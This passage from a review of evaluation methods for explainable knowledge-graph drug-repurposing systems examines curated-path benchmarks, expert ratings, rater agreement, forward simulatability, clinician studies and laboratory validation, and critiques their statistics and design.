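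A correct path ranked first for 5.9% of the pairs, in the top ten for 19.3% and in the top 100 for 61.3%. Without the demonstration paths, the agent ranked a correct path in the top ten for only 1.7%. The average percentile rank was 94.7%, but there are so many paths to rank that a high percentile can still mean a low position. For a pair with 3,320 paths, 94.7% corresponds to about 176th place.

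Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026), in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, report much higher scores for a method called XAIPath. It lists all the paths up to a set length between a drug and a disease, runs a trained graph neural network on each path alone, and ranks the paths by the score the network gives the drug–disease pair.

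The test began with 464 short explanations from DrugMechDB. The researchers applied XAIPath to 341 of them, but only 82 were present in NeDRex, the graph they used. They also tried two faster versions of XAIPath. One removes entities with more than 1,000 neighbours, and the other also groups similar paths and examines only the highest-scoring group.

| Version | Explanations tested | Curated path ranked first | Ranked first, on the same 62 explanations |
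|---|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 82 | 52% | 70% |
| Without heavily linked entities | 80 | 54% | 70% |
| Also with grouping | 62 | 71% | 71% |

Grouping loses 20 of the 82 explanations, and the 62 that remain are easier. On those 62, the full-graph version scores almost as well as the grouped version, with a difference of about one explanation (last column). This contradicts the conclusion of Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues that grouping improves the ranking. The real advantage of grouping is that it takes about a quarter of the time.

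The 52% also depends on leaving out explanations that the graph doesn't contain. The top path matched the curated one in about 43 cases, which is 52% of the 82 explanations in the graph but only 13% of all 341. The 13% better reflects what a user of this graph would experience, while the 52% is a fairer measure of the ranking method.

The researchers also edited the curated paths to fit NeDRex. They inserted genes between proteins and diseases, and they removed some biological processes and anatomical structures that had no equivalent in the graph. Under these rules, the protein path for sunitinib might become:

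sunitinib → VEGFR2 protein → VEGFR2 gene → renal cancer

A match with this version would confirm the drug's target but would not show that the method had found angiogenesis, the step that explains why the target matters to the tumour.

In *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested individual links instead of whole paths. Their method, DBR-X, retrieves 15 drugs similar to a given drug and finds the path types that connect them to the diseases they treat. It then follows the same path types from the given drug. A mask assigns a weight to each link in the resulting subgraph, much as in PaGE-Link, and favours paths through entities with a moderate number of neighbours.

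The researchers counted links in DrugMechDB's mechanisms as correct and all others as incorrect. They measured the edge hit rate, which is the share of the correct links that appear among the K links with the highest weights. Suppose a mechanism has three links, and the method ranks them 2nd, 9th and 40th. The hit rate is 0.67 for K = 10 and 1 for K = 50, although 47 of those 50 links are not in the mechanism. DBR-X reached a hit rate of 1 at large values of K, while three adapted methods, including GNNExplainer and PaGE-Link, levelled off between 0.35 and 0.40.

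The gap is large, but the main accuracy comparison used only 20 samples. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues also used DrugMechDB to show that favouring moderately linked entities works best. If they chose that setting on the same samples, the final score is probably somewhat too high. The finding still matters for judging relevance, because REx's reward is based on the assumption that rarer entities are more informative, whereas entities with very few links seemed to add noise in this test.

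A path that doesn't match a curated one may still be correct. For two clotting factors that treat haemophilia B, the agent in *KGML-xDTD* found many of the right proteins but could not reproduce the full mechanisms, because it could take only three steps and the graph lacked some of the relations. Curators also decide how much detail to include and which of several true routes to describe. TESSERA's path for benazepril was biologically sensible but scored zero because it took a different route from the curated one. Family relations, which Kumar-Singh and colleagues used for LinkLogic's benchmark, are easier to judge because people agree on what makes someone a grandparent.

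A matching path can also be wrong. The 2023 test did not compare relations, so it would count a path as correct if the path linked a drug to a protein by "activates", even if the drug inhibits that protein.

### Searching the literature

Where no curated mechanism exists, researchers often look for publications that support a path. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues did this for eplerenone, a heart drug that DBR-X predicted as a treatment for Camurati-Engelmann disease, a rare disorder in which bones thicken. The path goes through the gene TGFB1, which is mutated in the disease. One study had found that eplerenone prevents heart scarring by acting on TGF-β signalling. Another had found that blocking this signalling in the bones of mice helps restore normal bone formation.

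Both findings support the idea, but neither shows that eplerenone affects TGF-β signalling in bone. This is an example of a path whose steps hold in different settings. Researchers can also bias a literature search by looking only for supporting papers.

Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues report a case in which XAIPath's best path for capecitabine, a cancer drug, as a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy appeared to have no biological or logical basis. They suggest that researchers could discard a candidate drug when this happens. That would be reasonable if effective drugs usually had plausible paths, but a nonsensical path may also mean that the graph lacks the right links.

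### Whether the model used the path

Two of these studies also tested faithfulness, which the five criteria don't cover. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues removed the links on the top path for each of 3,480 drug–disease pairs, about three links per pair. The model's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.945. The paths therefore contained information that the model used. However, the paper doesn't compare this with removing three other links near the same drug and disease, so some of the fall might have occurred whichever nearby links were removed.

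For malaria, removing the top path lowered the scores of the ten leading drugs by 5.3% on average. The drops ranged from 0.05% to 14%, so the path had almost no effect on at least one drug's score.

Another test measured how easily the explanations change. When the researchers replaced 10% of the graph's links with new ones, 63% of the top paths stayed the same. The paths that changed usually kept the same kinds of entity but might, for example, replace one gene with another. This is reassuring for a user who wants a general type of explanation, but less so for a laboratory that needs to know which gene to test.

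Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues added random links to the graph and compared the mask's weights before and after. The correlation was about 0.85 for DBR-X and 0.75 for the adapted version of PaGE-Link. Deleting the highest-weighted links sharply changed DBR-X's representation of the disease, which is evidence that the model relied on them.

### Expert ratings

In 2025, Nunes and colleagues asked two life-science graduates familiar with drug repurposing to rate ten randomly chosen REx explanations. The graduates saw each one next to MINERVA's explanation of the same hypothesis and could look things up. They gave each explanation one score from 1 to 5 for overall quality.

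REx received higher ratings for all ten hypotheses. If the two systems were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 500 times. However, REx merges several paths and adds ontology classes, so both graduates may just have preferred fuller explanations. A single overall score also can't show which criteria REx met. The paper's conclusion mentions expert ratings across three benchmarks, but this test covered only Hetionet.

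The 2026 study by Nunes and colleagues was larger and used separate ratings. Eleven experts assessed explanations from MINERVA, PoLo, REx and RExLight, a version of REx without the ontology step. They rated three properties:

- **Validity:** whether the explanation agrees with established biomedical principles.
- **Relevance:** whether it highlights causal mechanisms that are informative for the prediction.
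- **Completeness:** whether it balances enough causal detail against brevity.

These are the average ratings out of 5 for two tasks, drug repurposing and predicting which proteins a drug acts on.

| System | Repurposing: validity | Relevance | Completeness | Drug targets: validity | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| PoLo | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
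| RExLight | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| REx | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Adding ontology classes raised validity by 0.2 to 0.3 points and relevance by 0.3, but barely changed completeness. This is the most direct evidence that the ontology step helps. The gains are modest compared with the standard deviations of individual ratings, which were about 0.9 to 1.2 on these measures. REx had most of its lead over MINERVA even without the ontology step.

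The higher validity ratings suggest that the classes made explanations seem more consistent with established biology, but they don't show that the paths contained fewer errors.

The definitions also combine criteria that can conflict. An explanation with too little detail and one with too much could receive the same completeness rating. A low relevance rating could mean that a path was vague or that it wasn't causal.

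### Explanations adapted to the reader

Nunes and colleagues based two personas on 15 written responses from the 11 experts. Elena prefers rigorous mechanisms, and Leo prefers short explanations. A clustering program put 13 of the responses in Elena's group and only two in Leo's, so Leo is based on a very small sample.

The researchers then used three questions to match each of the 22 participants to a persona, 10 to Elena and 12 to Leo. For each of ten hypotheses, participants compared a standard REx explanation with one from a version of REx trained on their persona's ratings.

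Elena's group preferred the adapted explanation in 76 of 100 choices (76.0%), and Leo's group preferred it in 76 of 120 (63.3%). The reported p value for Leo's group, 0.005, is about what we would expect if all 120 choices were independent. But only 12 people made them, and one person's choices are likely to resemble each other, so the p value makes the result look more certain than it is.

The study also can't show that matching people to personas caused the preference. No participant saw an explanation adapted to the other persona, so Leo's group might have liked Elena's explanations just as much. The tailored text may also account for part of the preference.

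It is hard to make an explanation both complete and simple. Some participants commented that the standard explanations were too detailed but still lacked necessary information. For one hypothesis, Elena's shorter explanation scored 4.40 for completeness and the standard one 2.55. For another, the standard explanation scored higher (4.09) than Elena's (3.20) or Leo's (3.00). Shortening an explanation can make it seem more or less complete, depending on what the program leaves out.

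### How far the raters agreed

The study measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares two kinds of variation:

ICC = 1 − (disagreement between raters ÷ differences between explanations)

A value of 1 means the raters agreed perfectly about how the explanations compared, and a value of 0 or less means the ratings contain no consistent ordering.

| Explanations | Raters | Relevance | Completeness | Validity |
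|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard REx | 22 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Adapted to Elena | 10 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Adapted to Leo | 12 | −1.40 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The −1.40 for Leo means that disagreement between raters was 2.4 times as large as the differences between explanations. Nunes and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the persona's small basis. Another possibility is that Leo's explanations were all about equally relevant, which would leave few real differences for the raters to agree on.

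Even the "moderate" agreement on standard explanations is weaker than it sounds, because these coefficients describe the average of a whole group. The usual formula for converting them to a single rater is:

single-rater ICC = ICC ÷ [k − (k − 1) × ICC]

Here k is the number of raters. For the relevance of standard explanations, this gives 0.64 ÷ (22 − 21 × 0.64) ≈ 0.07. One person's ratings therefore provide very little information about which REx explanations are more relevant than others.

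Group size also affects the comparison between rows. If individual raters agreed equally well, the ICC would be about 0.45 with 10 raters and about 0.49 with 12. Elena's 0.51 for relevance is therefore no worse than the result for standard explanations, but Leo's −1.40 is far too low to be explained by the smaller group size.

### Guessing the model's answer

An explanation should also help someone understand what the link prediction model will predict. *LP-DIXIT* (2025) introduced a way to measure this, and *GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) built it into a software library. A language model acts as the reader and tries to guess the link prediction model's answer to a query, first without the explanation and then with it. Using a language model as the reader makes it practical to repeat the test thousands of times.

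For each attempt, the guess scores 1 if it matches the link predictor's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The measure, called forward simulatability variation, is the difference:

F = score with the explanation − score without it

Suppose a link predictor answers the query (sunitinib, treats, ?) with renal cancer. These are two possible outcomes:

| Explanation | Guess without it | Guess with it | F |
|---|---|---|---|
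| Sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2 | Leukaemia (0) | Renal cancer (1) | 1, helpful |
| Sunitinib causes hypertension | Renal cancer (1) | Hypertension (0) | −1, harmful |

In the second case, the reader already knew what sunitinib treats, but the mention of hypertension led to a worse guess. If both guesses are right or both are wrong, F is 0 and the explanation is neutral.

An average of F can hide harmful explanations, because two helpful and two harmful ones average 0, just as four neutral ones do. Barile and colleagues therefore also report how many explanations are helpful, neutral and harmful.

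The measure tests whether an explanation helps readers guess the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the link predictor wrongly proposes prednisone for osteoporosis, an explanation counts as helpful when it leads the reader to guess osteoporosis. This is useful to a developer who wants to anticipate the model's mistakes, but it doesn't test any of the five criteria for scientific explanations.

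Path explanations would also have an unfair advantage over the library's built-in methods, because every path ends at the answer. Those methods, such as Kelpie and Data Poisoning, return sets of triples, which don't always reveal it. A reader who sees the class path for sunitinib can copy its last entity, so the vague class path would score as well as the protein path. A fairer test could hide the final entity, or show the reader equally long paths to several diseases and ask which disease the model ranked first.

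The measure is also less informative when a language model can already predict the link without an explanation, as with famous drugs. For example, a model can probably predict that sunitinib treats renal cancer without help, so even an excellent explanation can't score above 0.

According to *LP-DIXIT*, the measure broadly agrees with evaluations by human users. One dataset used to check this covers French royal families. People had rated its explanations from 0 to 1 for intuitiveness, and Barile and colleagues split the ratings by rank into three groups to match the values 1, 0 and −1. Some explanations therefore fall in the lowest group even if nobody found them misleading. An intuitive explanation also may not help anyone predict the model's answer.

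*LP-DIXIT* compared methods and found that the most effective explanations contained a single fact. This result supports simple explanations for a reader who wants to guess an answer, but a pharmacologist who wants to understand a mechanism usually needs several facts.

### Helping clinicians judge predictions

Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, tested whether paths help people make better decisions. Their system, TxGNN, uses a graph neural network to rank drugs for 17,080 diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. A second component scores each link in the graph from 0 to 1 for importance, then connects the drug to the disease through paths of important links.

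Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct. When they were shown the explanatory paths, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, but they took longer to decide.

This result is hard to interpret because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so a participant who accepted all of them would be right 75% of the time. Suppose that without paths, people accept half of the predictions at random. They would accept six of the 12 correct ones and reject two of the four wrong ones, for an accuracy of 50%. If seeing the paths then led them to accept every prediction, their accuracy would rise by half, from 50% to 75%, even though they would no longer reject any of the wrong ones.

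This may not be what happened, but the overall gain doesn't rule it out. Higher confidence would fit either account. Separate results for correct and incorrect predictions would help show which account is right, although the results for incorrect predictions would rest on only 48 judgements, from 12 participants judging four predictions each.

Huang and colleagues also found good evidence that the importance values reflect the model's behaviour. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Keeping only links with an importance above 0.5, about 600,000 of the graph's roughly four million links (15%), lowered accuracy only from 0.890 to 0.886. Keeping only the other links lowered it to 0.628. But a path that a clinician can read is a tiny part of those 600,000 links, so the test shows that the set as a whole is faithful, not that any particular path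 is.

### Laboratory evidence

Researchers can check in the laboratory whether the intermediate steps of a path respond to the drug. Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues (2024) did this for fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that affects learning and behaviour, in *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery*. They combined a reinforcement-learning model with an automatic filter that selects the rules and paths most relevant to a disease.

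The researchers compared the selected paths with preclinical data for two predicted drugs, sulindac and ibudilast. The paths correlated strongly with changes in the activity of selected genes and pathways.

Measuring gene activity after treatment gives better evidence for causal detail than a match with a database, because it shows what the drugs did. If a path includes a step in which ibudilast affects a certain gene, and that gene's activity changes after treatment, the experiment supports that step. But the activity may have changed because the condition improved, or as a side effect that didn't affect the condition.

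Other experiments support the predicted link more than the explanation for it. *Computing a cure for fragile-X syndrome* (Mohamad and Lepage, 2024) discusses a study in which ibudilast improved cognitive performance in a mouse model of the condition. This is encouraging evidence for the prediction, at least in mice, but the improvement alone doesn't confirm any path because the drug could have worked through a different mechanism.

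Explanations could also help laboratories choose better experiments. Perdomo-Quinteiro, Wolstencroft and colleagues give this as a purpose of their method in *Knowledge Graphs and Explainable AI for Drug Repurposing on Rare Diseases*, because biologists can test only a few candidates. None of the studies here tested this directly, which would mean giving two groups of biologists the same ranked list of drugs, showing the paths to only one group, and comparing how many of each group's chosen drugs succeed.

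### Criteria that still lack a direct test

Universal coherence has the least evidence. Experts have rated whether explanations agree with established biology, but none of these studies used a reasoner to check the paths for contradictions. Researchers could test coherence by adding known errors to a graph, such as the false link from aspirin to the gene TIA1, and counting how many of the resulting explanations a method rejects.

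The expert studies use a single rating for simplicity and completeness. Researchers could measure simplicity separately by removing paths from an explanation one at a time and checking when experts' judgment of the hypothesis changes. Paths that can be removed without changing that judgment would be candidates for deletion.

There is more evidence for the relevance and completeness of path explanations than for their causal detail. This evidence comes mostly from ratings and from comparisons with curated mechanisms. Some laboratory experiments support the causal detail, but they did not test whether blocking an intermediate step stopped the drug from working.

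Most of these tests also use treatments already known to work, so they can't show how often a method finds an equally convincing path for a drug that doesn't work. The data to test this already exist. *KGML-xDTD* assembled 33,189 drug–disease pairs labelled "not treat", including contraindications and treatments from terminated clinical trials, and used them to train its predictor. Researchers could generate explanations for a sample of these pairs, mix them with explanations of real treatments, and ask experts to tell the two apart.
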